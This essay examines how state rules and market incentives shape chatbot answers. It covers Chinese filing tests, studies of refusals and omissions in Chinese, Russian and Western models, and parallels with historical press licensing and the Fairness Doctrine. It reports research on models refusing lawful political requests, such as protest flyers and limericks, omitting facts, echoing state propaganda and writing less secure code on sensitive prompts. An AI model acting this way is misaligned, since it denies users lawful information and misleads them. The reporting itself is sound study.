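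Omission is the hardest of the three to measure. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that Chinese censors had targeted. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare the two. The service blocked or gave no response to 12 topics (1.9%). For another 72 topics (11.1%), the reasoning mentioned words from the question but the final answer contained none of them. This never happened with 20 comparison topics, such as the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics.

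The 1.9% is not directly comparable with Pan and Xu's 36% for DeepSeek because the two studies counted refusals differently. Qiu and colleagues counted only error messages and blank replies, so a polite apology would probably have been counted among the 72. Their method also shows less about what the model knew than it seems to, because the reasoning could repeat the words of the question without containing any facts about the topic.

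### Russian models and political figures

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of countries in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. The Ghent University team collected 156,486 answers from 14 models to the request "Tell me about" followed by the name of a politician, activist, diplomat or soldier. The requests covered 2,371 people and the six official languages of the United Nations. Only 3.3% of the answers were refusals.

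The two Russian models, Sberbank's GigaChat and YandexGPT, had very high refusal rates in Russian, and they refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, also refused more often when asked about people born in China than about others. The third Chinese model, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan, rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but left out a good deal about them.

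Some of the Russian refusals were identical replies to different questions, which suggests that a filter had replaced the model's answer. *GigaChat Family* (2025), the developers' description of their models, confirms that the version available to other companies' software includes a "censorship filter" against inappropriate content. Such replies are common enough that *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a set of tests for Russian-language models, has a separate category for answers missing "because of the censor". It quotes the stock reply that generative models cannot discuss such topics.

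These results cannot show what an approval rule does, because Noels and colleagues describe Chinese and European rules on AI but no Russian equivalent of filing. Russian companies may be obeying general speech laws, guessing what officials want or avoiding embarrassment. With its default safety settings, Google's Gemini refused more than any other Western model, and most often about people from the United States and other developed countries, although no government had to approve its answers. A company can apparently become cautious about its own country's politicians without a licensing system.

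In the study, a fact counted as omitted if one model left it out and at least 80% of the models mentioned it. If that many models mentioned that a politician had faced accusations of war crimes, for instance, leaving the accusations out of a biography counted as an omission. Models that write short answers will omit more facts, and Wenxiaoyan wrote short answers. Most of the models were also Western, so the test partly measured how far a model departed from a Western consensus. For people born in China, the models agreed on an accusation of a crime in only 9 of 57 cases, too few to support much of a conclusion.

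### Whether the approval rules are the cause

Chinese and American models differ in their training text, their customers and their developers' ideas of safety, as well as in the laws that apply to them. To try to separate these explanations, the researchers looked for patterns that only state control would produce. This worked better for some explanations than others.

Lower capability alone does not explain the Chinese models' answers. Pan and Xu found a much smaller gap on less sensitive questions, and a model that can plan a petition in Canada has the skill to plan one in China. Liu and colleagues also asked the four Chinese models to classify requests instead of carrying them out. Three completed the task, and they correctly recognised 95.2% of political criticism as involving no organising, yet the models refused much of it in the normal test.

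Ordinary safety training is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Organising a strike is more likely to lead to arrest in Guangzhou than in Lyon, so a cautious developer might train its model not to help with one there, whatever the law required. The American models in the same experiment refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others. Safety training could account for some of the Chinese models' 86.1% refusal rate, but it is unlikely to account for the whole difference, and it gives a developer little reason to train its model to call a detention centre a school.

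The researchers fail to rule out training text as an explanation. Pan and Xu chose their 30 less sensitive subjects partly by checking that Baidu's censored search engine returned information about them. The Chinese web therefore had plenty of text on these subjects and less on the others. A model trained mainly on that text would do well on the 30 and badly on the rest even if filing rules had no effect on its developer. Comparing languages doesn't settle the matter, since a model trained mostly on Chinese text may have the same gaps in English.

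Yang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. The two models from outside China, Meta's Llama and Mistral's Pixtral, gave answers with official framing 6.4% of the time in Chinese and 1.6% in English. Neither developer needed Chinese approval for these models, so the difference probably comes from their Chinese training text, which includes state media material.

Approval rules can also affect a model's answers through its training text. China's national standard makes providers screen their sources and filter what they collect, so the rules may have caused some of the gaps in a recent model's training text. Older gaps come from decades of censorship before chatbots existed, and they would remain even if China abolished filing.

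Market choices are hard to separate from the law for a similar reason. Pan and Xu argue that if customers' tastes explained the refusals, the gap would also appear on harmless subjects. But a company that wanted to avoid a scandal would train its chatbot to avoid Tiananmen and still answer questions about the charity law. In China the most likely scandal is one with the government, so the company's commercial caution may depend on the rules.

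Comparing models over time would help most, but the researchers have little data for this. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested dates from before the 2023 Measures took effect, and it refused much less often than the three later Chinese models. This is one model, and its developers' academic background may have made them more open. Pan and Xu do not treat the difference as proof.

China's filing rule applies to services that companies offer to the public, while Frank and Yang tested models that anyone can download, which makes their results harder to tie to the rule. In Frank's tests, Alibaba's Qwen gave the official line and Zhipu's GLM gave the facts, though both companies work under the same Chinese law. One possible reason is that Zhipu relies more on filters in its public chatbot, which the downloaded model would lack. In other cases the restrictions are clearly part of the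 model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan, reports earlier research in which DeepSeek-R1's restrictions passed to smaller models that learned from it.

The best evidence that the rules matter comes from officials and companies, not from the experiments. In a report quoted by Pan and Xu, the regulator credits its 2025 enforcement campaign with results at several companies: BaiChuan gave up questionable data sources, and others blocked political content more accurately. Together with the filing tests, this makes it very likely that the rules change some answers. The experiments show that the answers differ in the direction the rules would push them, but not how many would be different without filing. All three teams that compared Chinese and foreign models for this purpose say their designs cannot establish cause.

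A direct test would compare a chatbot's answers before and after a provincial office asked the company to change them. The office and the company have both sets of answers, but outside researchers do not.

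## Chilling effects beyond what the rules require

A company can restrict its chatbot's answers more than the law requires without being told to, and it often has a financial reason to do so. Comparing the answers before and after an official asked for changes would therefore miss any that the company had already removed to avoid complaints.

### Why refusing too much is cheap

Regulators punish a provider for unlawful answers but do not reward it for lawful ones. As CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) explains, a firm that complies escapes the penalty whether it "barely cleared the compliance threshold" or took a completely safe position. A provider that cannot tell where the threshold lies will therefore want a safety margin.

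An example with invented figures shows how large the margin can be. Suppose users ask a chatbot a million questions a year about each of four subjects, and the provider earns one cent per answer, or $10,000 a year per subject. If officials decide that its answers on a subject are unlawful, the fines, legal fees and lost business will cost it $1 million. The expected loss on each subject is $1 million multiplied by the chance of that decision.

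| Subject | Chance that officials object | Expected loss | Revenue | Provider's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City crime statistics | 0.5% | $5,000 | $10,000 | Answer |
| Police shootings | 5% | $50,000 | $10,000 | Refuse |
| Strikes | 20% | $200,000 | $10,000 | Refuse |
| How to start a riot | 90% | $900,000 | $10,000 | Refuse |

The answers about police shootings and strikes are probably lawful, but the provider loses money by giving them. Answering makes financial sense only when the chance of an objection is below 1% ($10,000 ÷ $1,000,000). Users may value the answers far more than the provider does. If each answer about police shootings were worth ten cents to the person who asked, the answers would be worth $100,000 in total, twice the expected loss. The provider would still refuse, because it collects only $10,000 of that value.

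The result depends heavily on the size of the penalty. Under China's rules for companion chatbots, the highest fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. At a 5% risk, the expected loss would be only $1,500, so the provider would answer. An order to suspend the whole service would cost far more. Chinese regulators can order this, and the US government can suspend a vendor's model under the final GSA clause. These powers probably encourage more caution than the fines do.

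A company that refuses to answer may lose users to a chatbot that does. Vague rules can also make companies too bold, since a company that breaks one may never face a penalty. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a paper by Craswell and Calfee for the FTC's Bureau of Economics, models how profit-maximising firms choose when they have only a rough idea of how a court will apply a standard. In the model, whether a firm does too much or too little to comply depends on what extra caution costs it. Dropping one political subject usually costs a chatbot company very little.

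Two of Google's decisions fit this pattern, though it had other reasons for both. It stopped Gemini from answering election questions in India, and it removed Gemma from a developer website after a complaint about one false answer.

### American radio before and after 1987

American radio allows a before-and-after comparison that nobody has made for chatbots. From 1949 to 1987 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, applied the Fairness Doctrine. It required stations to cover controversial issues that mattered to their communities and to give opposing views a reasonable opportunity to be heard.

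The duty to cover controversial issues was easy to satisfy because the FCC let stations decide how, but the duty to carry opposing views was riskier. Any controversial programme could lead to a complaint, an FCC inquiry, legal costs, an order to give the other side free airtime and, in the worst case, the loss of the station's licence. Stations could avoid most of this risk by playing music instead.

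*"Chilling" the Internet?* (Hazlett and Sosa, 1998) describes how politicians exploited the risk. In the early 1960s the Democratic National Committee organised complaints against conservative broadcasters and won 1,678 hours of free airtime. Bill Ruder, an official in the Kennedy administration, later said the aim was to make the challenges so costly that stations would find it "too expensive to continue". President Nixon's staff later threatened television networks with complaints.

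The newsman Dan Rather told the FCC about his early job at a radio station owned by a Houston newspaper. He recalled that the newspaper's journalists did not worry about the FCC, but those at the station discussed what the agency might think of a particular report.

In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine but said it would reconsider if the doctrine proved to reduce coverage of public issues. The FCC repealed the doctrine in 1987, which let economists test whether it had done so. *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (Hazlett and Sosa, 1997) used an industry yearbook that lists each station's main formats, and counted news, talk and public affairs as informational.

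Informational formats on AM radio rose from 4.29% of the total in 1975 to 27.60% in 1995. Almost all of the increase, 20.89 percentage points, came after the FCC abandoned the Fairness Doctrine in 1987. The FCC had already dropped its guidelines on the minimum amount of non-entertainment programming in 1981, with little effect. The timing suggests that the doctrine had discouraged stations from broadcasting talk.

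Critics think other changes explain much of the growth in talk radio. Andrew Schwartzman, a media lawyer quoted in Chinni's *Is the Fairness Doctrine Fair Game?*, credits cheaper satellite distribution, which let stations buy a proven national host instead of developing a local one. He also points out that the conservative host Rush Limbaugh was on the air before 1987. *Understanding the Rise of Talk Radio* (2011) attributes the growth mainly to digital music technology and to deregulation of the radio business, which helped large companies replace local programmes with mass-produced ones.

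Hazlett and Sosa's figures also suggest another cause. The doctrine applied to FM stations too, but the share of them with informational formats rose only from 4.64% to 7.39% between 1975 and 1995. AM has poorer sound, which matters more for music than for speech, and the number of FM stations doubled. AM stations that were losing their music listeners had a strong reason to switch to talk, whatever the FCC did. Repeal made the switch safer, but it is hard to say how many stations would have switched without it.

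Pickard (2018), in *The Strange Life and Death of the Fairness Doctrine*, is more sympathetic to the policy and complains that people forget it also required broadcasters to cover public issues. He accepts that its repeal and the rise of conservative talk radio are probably connected, though he thinks Limbaugh's campaign against its return may have exaggerated the link. He reports that only one broadcaster, the preacher Carl McIntire, seems to have lost a licence directly because of the doctrine. That fits the calculation above, where a small chance of a very large loss is enough to change a company's behaviour.

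### Authors who kept quiet

Economists could count radio formats because stations declared them every year, but there is no comparable record of self-censorship under press licensing. Unwritten books cannot be listed by title, and authors who cut dangerous passages seldom explained why. Most of the evidence comes from letters, memoirs and books that were published late.

John Milton wrote in *Areopagitica* that learned men he had met in Italy, where the Church controlled printing, told him nobody there had written anything but "flattery and fustian" for many years. Milton was arguing against licensing, so he had a reason to choose accounts that supported his case. His own experience with *Paradise Lost* shows that authors did not always give in. His early biographer John Toland wrote that the licenser objected to lines in which an eclipse of the sun "with fear of change perplexes monarchs",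 but Milton kept them. A more timid poet might have cut the lines before submitting the poem, and historians would not know they had ever existed.

In 1633 the French philosopher René Descartes was living in the Dutch Republic and preparing to publish *The World*, which assumed that the earth moves round the sun. When he heard that the Roman Inquisition had condemned Galileo for the same view, he withheld the book, although the Inquisition had no power over him where he lived. He explained his reason in letters to his friend Marin Mersenne. The book appeared only after his death.

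Even when an author clearly kept silent, licensing may not have been the reason. Locke published his *Two Treatises of Government* anonymously in 1689, after James II had fled, though historians think he wrote much of it about ten years earlier. The Licensing Act had lapsed for part of that time, and the law of treason was a greater danger. In 1683 prosecutors used an unpublished manuscript by the republican Algernon Sidney as evidence against him, and he was beheaded.

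Historians can also look for a rise in output when controls collapse, as economists did for radio. The number of titles printed in England grew severalfold between 1640 and 1642, after the Star Chamber fell. But the country was also heading into civil war, which gave people more to write about and more readers. A count of titles also doesn't show whether a writer had earlier held back out of fear, been stopped by the licensers, or had nothing to say until then.

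### Protest flyers for people in Australia

Chilling effects are easier to study in a chatbot, because researchers can ask it for the same thing about different governments and count the refusals. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, describes such a test. The Board is a group of outside experts that reviews Meta's content decisions on its social networks. Meta funds the Board through a trust but had no part in the study, which included one of Meta's models.

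In March 2026 the Board's researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place they asked for a protest flyer criticising the authorities and for a satirical limerick. The targets were a named leader, an office such as the presidency, a governing institution and the government as a whole. They made each request five times, in English, from an internet address in Australia, where both kinds of material are legal.

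The models refused 14% of the requests about permissive places and 34% of those about restrictive ones. For China the figure was 45%, according to Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*. The companies differed greatly:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
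| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

The researchers also used a statistical model that allows for variation among language models, places and targets. They estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places, with a confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.1. The interval is wide, which is unsurprising with only ten places, but even its lower end is a substantial difference.

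Some refusals cited foreign law. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the King of Thailand because of lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to a monarch. Llama's refusal to make a flyer about Xi Jinping mentioned that such material may be illegal in China. Other refusals cited the safety of protesters or a general policy against criticising political leaders. Claude Sonnet 4 cited this policy in refusing a flyer about Saudi Arabia's crown prince, but it produced all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles III, so the policy can hardly have been general.

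The Board warns that such explanations are unreliable and says it cannot determine the cause of the pattern. The training text, post-training and deliberate restrictions could all contribute. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions and that Meta declined to comment.

Fear of punishment doesn't convincingly explain every company's refusals. Google sells advertising and software in Thailand and might worry about its business there. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, so it has much less to fear from Chinese regulators, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for flyers about Xi.

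The results for Taiwan also suggest that local law alone does not explain the refusals. Taiwan protects political speech, but requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above one of the restrictive ones. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% of those about the other permissive places. Perhaps developers train their models to be careful with any subject that resembles an international dispute.

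Excessive caution in post-training fits the results better. Models refused to write flyers more often than limericks, and a flyer can draw people to a protest. When the researchers asked for opinions instead, the refusal rate was 41% for both groups of places. Llama never recommended supporting the authorities in a restrictive place, and nearly always cited human rights as the reason, but it refused every request for a flyer about Xi. A model that had simply absorbed Chinese propaganda would be unlikely to do both.

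When models advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% of their written reasoning mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. That advice is sensible for someone in Riyadh, but it warns someone planning a march in Brisbane about a danger that exists in another country.

The study used only one wording for each request and bypassed the companies' consumer apps, which may behave differently. It also switched off the extra filters that the cloud services offer. Companies have released newer models since March, so the individual percentages are out of date.

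### State media in the training text

A government can also affect a foreign company's model without frightening the company. *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026), uses six studies to trace one way this can happen. The researchers first looked at CulturaX, a public collection of web text that developers can use for training. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with newspaper articles that followed government scripts or with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. That was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other websites had copied the text.

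Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text commercial models were trained on, so the researchers tested for memorised phrases by giving the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them, at least as often as they completed common phrases from Chinese web text, so they were probably trained on text containing those phrases.

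To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, and trained it further to predict text. They trained separate copies on scripted news, on other articles from state-controlled media with similar subjects and dates, and on a random sample of Chinese web text. They then asked political questions in Chinese and compared each copy's answers with the original model's. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, compared with about half the time expected if the training had made no difference.

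The other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but less so. After 64,000 documents, the model trained on scripted news described China as a democracy, not an autocracy, while the version trained on general web text still described it as an autocracy.

This experiment shows that scripted news can cause the change, but it may overstate how large the change is. Llama 2 had been trained on very little Chinese text, so a few thousand articles made up a large share of its Chinese training data, whereas they would be a tiny share of a commercial model's.

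For commercial models, the researchers compared answers across languages. A model draws more heavily on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, so state media should affect its Chinese answers more than its English ones. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated each pair of answers into one language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer came from which language, judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time.

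When an AI judge replaced the human judges, the figure for four commercial models ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. Real users' questions produced a similar pattern. In 37 other countries whose language is spoken mostly in that country, models also tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language where the press was less free. Messing (2026), one of the researchers, repeated the main tests on newer models and found that the gap between Chinese and English remained.

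The comparison of languages has a weakness, since people who write in Chinese may think better of China's government for reasons unrelated to scripts. The researchers accept that none of the six studies is decisive alone, so they rely on all six together. The combined evidence is strong that state media affects the answers, but weaker on how much.

Chinese censorship influences language models through their training data, but this is not a chilling effect in the strict sense, which requires a speaker who holds back. When GPT-3.5 describes the Communist Party warmly in Chinese, OpenAI has not held anything back and may not know that the model's answers differ by language. No official has given the company an order or a warning. Chinese journalists and bloggers held back years earlier, and the models learned from the text that the censors left.

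A court could not fix this by striking down an order or stopping an official from making threats, because the influence comes from text that is already online. The developer would have to choose different training text or correct the model during post-training. The researchers think the effect has so far been unintentional, but they worry that governments will now publish material to influence models.

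The Oversight Board's results probably have a different cause. Its researchers asked their questions in English, for which Waight and colleagues found a weaker effect, and they counted refusals rather than favourable opinions.

### Chinese slogans in answers about other countries

Chinese developers face both kinds of influence, since they train on the same text and must also pass the filing tests. The rules concern China's own political system and image, but the effects sometimes reach questions about other countries. In *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, reports testing four Chinese models in April 2026. It asked each model the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan, on subjects from cooking to political opposition.

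Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia, then praised the Communist Party's leadership and the "construction of a community with a shared future for mankind", one of Xi Jinping's slogans. CEIAS had an AI system, Claude, score each answer from 0 to 3 according to how much China displaced the country in the question, and counted a 2 or 3 as significant. On politically sensitive subjects, Kimi's answers reached that level about a third of the time and DeepSeek's about a quarter. Whether the country was friendly to China made little difference. Questions about food, geography or education usually got normal answers, except for Taiwan, where even a question about food could produce a statement that the island belongs to China.

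Questions in Mandarin made the problem worse. On the ten most sensitive subjects, the average share of significant cases rose from 24% in English to 59%. The models differed a good deal:

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

CEIAS thinks China's content rules are the likely cause. No rule requires a chatbot to answer a question about Estonian human rights with a Chinese slogan, so if CEIAS is right, the effect goes beyond what the law requires. The filing tests could contribute to this because they penalise forbidden answers and some refusals, but not loyal statements on the wrong subject. A company that trains its model to give official answers whenever words such as "opposition" or "human rights" appear would lose few marks if the model did the same for questions about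 Estonia.

But Qwen's developer works under the same rules, and its model was much less affected, so the rules do not make the problem inevitable. How each company trains its model must matter too. Waight and colleagues' findings would also lead us to expect the pattern in Mandarin, even without filing.

The spillover may extend beyond political answers. CEIAS cites a test by the security company CrowdStrike of code written by DeepSeek-R1. Severe security flaws were up to 50% more likely when the request mentioned a politically sensitive detail, such as the code being for use in Tibet. This looks like an accident of training, since no regulator would want that result and DeepSeek would gain nothing from it.

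CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and did not have a full panel of people check Claude's scores. It also queried the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies, some of which may add their own instructions. A user of Kimi's own app might therefore get a different answer about Australia.

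## Whether such rules protect established firms

Chinese companies have to spend money to pass the filing tests, and a large company can afford that more easily than a small one. A rule about what chatbots say can therefore also affect which companies offer them. Critics of regulation often argue that such rules protect incumbents, the firms already established in a market when a rule takes effect. A rule can do this by imposing about the same cost on every company, which is a greater burden for a small one. The state can also give established firms a privilege, such as a monopoly, in return for help policing the trade.

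### The same cost at two sizes

As an invented example, suppose a content rule costs every provider $500,000 a year for test questions, lawyers, and staff who check answers, and each user brings in $24 a year.

| | Provider with 10,000 users | Provider with 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost per user | $50 | $0.05 |
| Revenue | $240,000 | $240 million |
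| Cost as a share of revenue | 208% | 0.2% |

The small provider would have to close or find investors to cover its losses, because it would need almost 21,000 users just to pay for compliance ($500,000 ÷ $24). The cost would barely affect the large provider.

Waiting for approval could cost a new company even more. A start-up with ten employees who each cost $10,000 a month would spend $600,000 during a six-month wait, before it had any customers. A large company could pay its staff during the wait with income from its other products.

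Some costs grow with the number of users, since a popular chatbot attracts more complaints and more attention from officials. If monitoring cost another 50 cents per user, the large provider would pay an extra $5 million and the small one an extra $5,000. The small provider's total cost per user would still be about 90 times higher. Governments can narrow the gap with simpler procedures for small companies or extra duties for large ones. For example, China's rules on companion chatbots require a new safety assessment when a service reaches a million registered users.

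### A legal limit on the number of printers

The English Licensing Act of 1662 protected incumbents much more directly. Parliament said in the preamble that there was no surer way to prevent seditious books than "reducing and limiting the number of Printing Presses". Fewer printers would be easier to watch and would also face less competition.

Parliament limited the number of master printers to twenty, but did not close any printing houses to reach that limit. According to the text at British History Online, it let the number fall as masters died or left the trade, and admitted nobody new in the meantime. After that, the archbishop of Canterbury and the bishop of London would choose who filled each vacancy. The Act also allowed only four master type founders. Most master printers could keep two presses, but those who had been Master or Upper Warden of their Company could keep three. A master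 could take one, two or three apprentices, depending on his rank in the Company, which also limited the future supply of printers.

The Act kept most printing in London. Outside the capital, it allowed presses only at the two universities and in York, where printers could not produce Bibles or any book that belonged to a member of the Stationers' Company. Reprinting a book that a licenser had already approved posed little danger to the government, so the ban on members' books mainly protected those members. Parliament also banned imports of English books printed abroad, partly to encourage the trade at home.

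Ownership of titles was the Company's most valuable privilege. The exclusive right to print a registered book never expired. Under the Act, a pirate owed six shillings and eightpence for each copy, half of which went to the owner if he sued within six months. A printer who pirated 500 copies would have owed almost £167, more than thirty times what Samuel Simmons had paid for *Paradise Lost*. In 1695 the Commons complained that the register let the Company's members claim titles to the labour and right of others, according to the list of reasons at British History Online. They also complained that people who wanted to sell books had to pay the Company for the freedom to trade.

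The members wanted different protections. Kazan (2023), in *Liberating the Press*, explains that booksellers wanted many printers because competition kept printing cheap, while printers wanted few. In November 1660 a group of printers asked the king for a company of their own. According to Deazley, they called it "the only means" of preventing seditious and heretical books. They asked again in 1663 but never got one. Kazan finds in the 1663 petition a veiled threat that printers without a monopoly would have to print treason to make a living.

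The printers and the booksellers were both asking the government to treat their commercial interests as a matter of public safety. The stationers had made similar arguments before the Star Chamber decree of 1586 and the Licensing Order of 1643. But the government got less help in return than it expected. Roger L'Estrange, the Surveyor of the Press, pointed out in 1663 that despite the many seditious books published since the king's return, no bookseller had been fined and only one had been prosecuted. Booksellers had more to gain from hunting for pirated copies of their own titles than from hunting for seditious books.

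### The trade after 1695

After the Act expired, the number of presses in London rose from 50 in 1695 to 150 in 1705, according to the histories Kazan cites. A printer had set up in Bristol by the end of May 1695, the month the Act lapsed. Shrewsbury had a press by 1696 and Exeter by 1698.

Newspapers grew even faster. At the start of 1695 the official *London Gazette* was the only one. By the end of the year readers could also buy the *Post Boy*, the *Flying Post* and the *Post Man*. London got its first daily, the *Daily Courant*, in 1702, and by 1704 newspapers were selling 44,000 copies a week. About two dozen provincial papers had appeared by the mid-1720s. According to History Today's *Newspapers and Politics in the 18th century*, English printers produced fewer than a million newspapers a year in 1690 and fourteen million in 1780.

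A newspaper was cheap to start. Black, a historian of the English press, notes that a printer needed no special equipment or trained staff. The printer could try out a paper and go back to other work if it failed. Governments on the Continent still granted privileges that kept such newcomers out. The end of licensing therefore mattered most in the part of the trade that was otherwise easy to enter.

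It is unclear how much of the growth came from the end of the Act, because demand for news was also rising. The Act had also lapsed in 1679, and Reed, who studied a collection of the period's newspapers, reports that by the end of that year there were more papers than at any time since 1649. But the country was also in a panic over an alleged Catholic plot to kill the king. When the Act lapsed again in 1695, England was at war with France and political parties were forming. Kazan adds that investors in the new institutions of public credit, which dated from 1694, wanted reliable information. Newspapers multiplied after both lapses, so the Act had likely held them back, but politics probably explains part of the growth each time.

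Book publishing changed much less. Printers in provincial towns could now produce books, but few did, and UWM Libraries attributes London's continued dominance partly to its greater resources. The law had favoured London for more than a century, so some of those resources may have come from earlier protection. Even so, London's lead lasted for decades after the privilege ended.

### The Statute of Anne

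Some established firms wanted the old rules back. Barker reports that London printers called for continued regulation to protect their trade. The owners of titles cared little whether a licenser approved their books, but without the Act they had no clear legal protection against pirated editions.

The Stationers' Company's reaction to the first proposed replacement for the Licensing Act shows that it wanted to protect its property in books. Edward Clarke's committee drafted a bill in 1695 that would have kept licensing for books on religion, history, law and affairs of state but did not mention property in books. Within days, the Company held an emergency meeting and decided to petition the Commons. The bill failed, as did the other attempts to replace the Act over the following years.

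The Company then changed its argument. In 1706 John How, a stationer, argued that learned men would stop writing useful books unless the law protected their income. The Company petitioned again in 1707 and 1709, this time writing mainly about authors. Some authors had complained about piracy themselves. Daniel Defoe wrote that a man could study for seven years to finish a work and see a pirate sell it for a quarter of the price.

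Parliament passed the Statute of Anne in April 1710. It gave an author, or whoever had bought the author's rights, the sole right to print a new book for 14 years. If the author was still alive then, he got another 14. Books already in print received 21 years of protection. Owners had to register their titles with the Stationers' Company to seek the law's penalties against pirates, but they did not have to be members, and no official had to approve a book's contents.

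The statute separated ownership of a book from permission to publish it, so Parliament could protect the trade from piracy without reviving censorship. The large London booksellers remained powerful because authors usually sold them their rights. Some booksellers also claimed an older, permanent right to their titles, and the House of Lords did not reject that claim until 1774.

### Censorship in Venice

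The English Act both banned some books and limited the number of printers, so its history does not show what a ban alone would do to competition. Venice provides a closer test because it had no publishers' guild until 1604. The Catholic Inquisition began work there in 1547, and in 1559 the Church issued the first index of prohibited books that Venice widely enforced.

Comino, Galasso and Graziano (2024), in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, divided the city's main publishers by whether, before 1547, they had printed books that later appeared on an index. After 1559 the firms that had printed such books published 6.6 fewer new editions a year relative to the others, about 49% below the number expected if the earlier gap between the groups had continued. Leaving out the banned titles hardly changed the result, so these firms had also cut back on books that were not banned.

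The 49% overstates how much the exposed firms lost, because some of their business went to their rivals. When the economists compared both groups with 20 German and Swiss publishers, they found that about half of the gap came from a decline among the exposed firms and half from growth among the others. The exposed firms' market share also fell by 3.4 percentage points relative to the others, and they survived for 38 fewer years on average.

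An average of 5.5 new firms entered the Venetian market each year up to 1559, and 7 a year afterwards, especially in the kinds of publishing that the Inquisition had targeted most. This comparison over time cannot rule out other reasons for the increase, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that censorship always protects established firms. Censorship there hurt established firms that had printed books the Inquisition objected to and helped those that had not. Similarly, a chatbot company whose older model breaks a new rule may have more to undo than one that trains its first model to comply.

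Peter Murrell and Peter Grajzl studied English texts from 1525 to 1700. They used a language model to help rate how strict censorship was each year, and compared subjects that censors targeted with subjects they left alone. According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Data on the effects of censorship in early modern England*, censorship reduced output, but output recovered within ten years. To the economists' surprise, writing on the censored subjects also became more innovative. These results concern the texts, so they do not show whether the recovered output came from the same printers or new ones.

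### The number of filed chatbots in China

China does not limit the number of providers, and the number of approved services has grown quickly. The counts below come from Cui (2025) for 2023 to July 2025, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) for the end of 2025, Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) for June 2026, and the Cyberspace Administration of China for October 2026.

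| Date | Services that had completed filing | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | Not given |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 (calculated from MLex's figures) |
| July 2025 | More than 490 | Not given |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

About 37 services a month completed filing in 2025, and about 50 a month did so in the first ten months of 2026. This is strong evidence that filing has not closed the market to newcomers. It would be stronger if the regulator also published how many companies gave up on filing, how many approved services have since shut down, and how many belong to the same company.

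Registration, the shorter procedure for a company that builds on another company's filed model, has grown even faster than filing. From July to October 2026, the registration list gained 357 applications and the filing list gained 257 services. Registration reduces a small company's fixed costs, but it also makes the company a customer of a provider that has already passed the tests. That could help large providers keep their position, although a small company can choose among many filed models.

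### What filing costs

The work that filing requires can be roughly estimated from the national standard. A company needs at least 3,000 test questions. People must check 1,000 answers and 4,000 items of training data, and somebody may also have to read the 600 answers from the two refusal tests. Suppose that writing a question takes five minutes and checking an answer or item takes two:

- Writing the questions: 3,000 × 5 minutes = 250 hours.
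- Checking: 5,600 × 2 minutes = about 187 hours.

One person could do this in about 11 weeks, or about half a year if the company followed NetEase's advice and prepared 10,000 questions. Keyword lists, documents and the officials' requests for changes would add to the time. A company that could afford to train its own large model could also afford this work, since the computing power for training would cost far more.

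The older algorithm filing is required on top of this. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, call the combination "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. The extra filing adds paperwork, but the main burden for a start-up is probably the wait for approval. Officials have no deadline, so a small company can't tell its investors when it will be able to launch.

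### Where the users are

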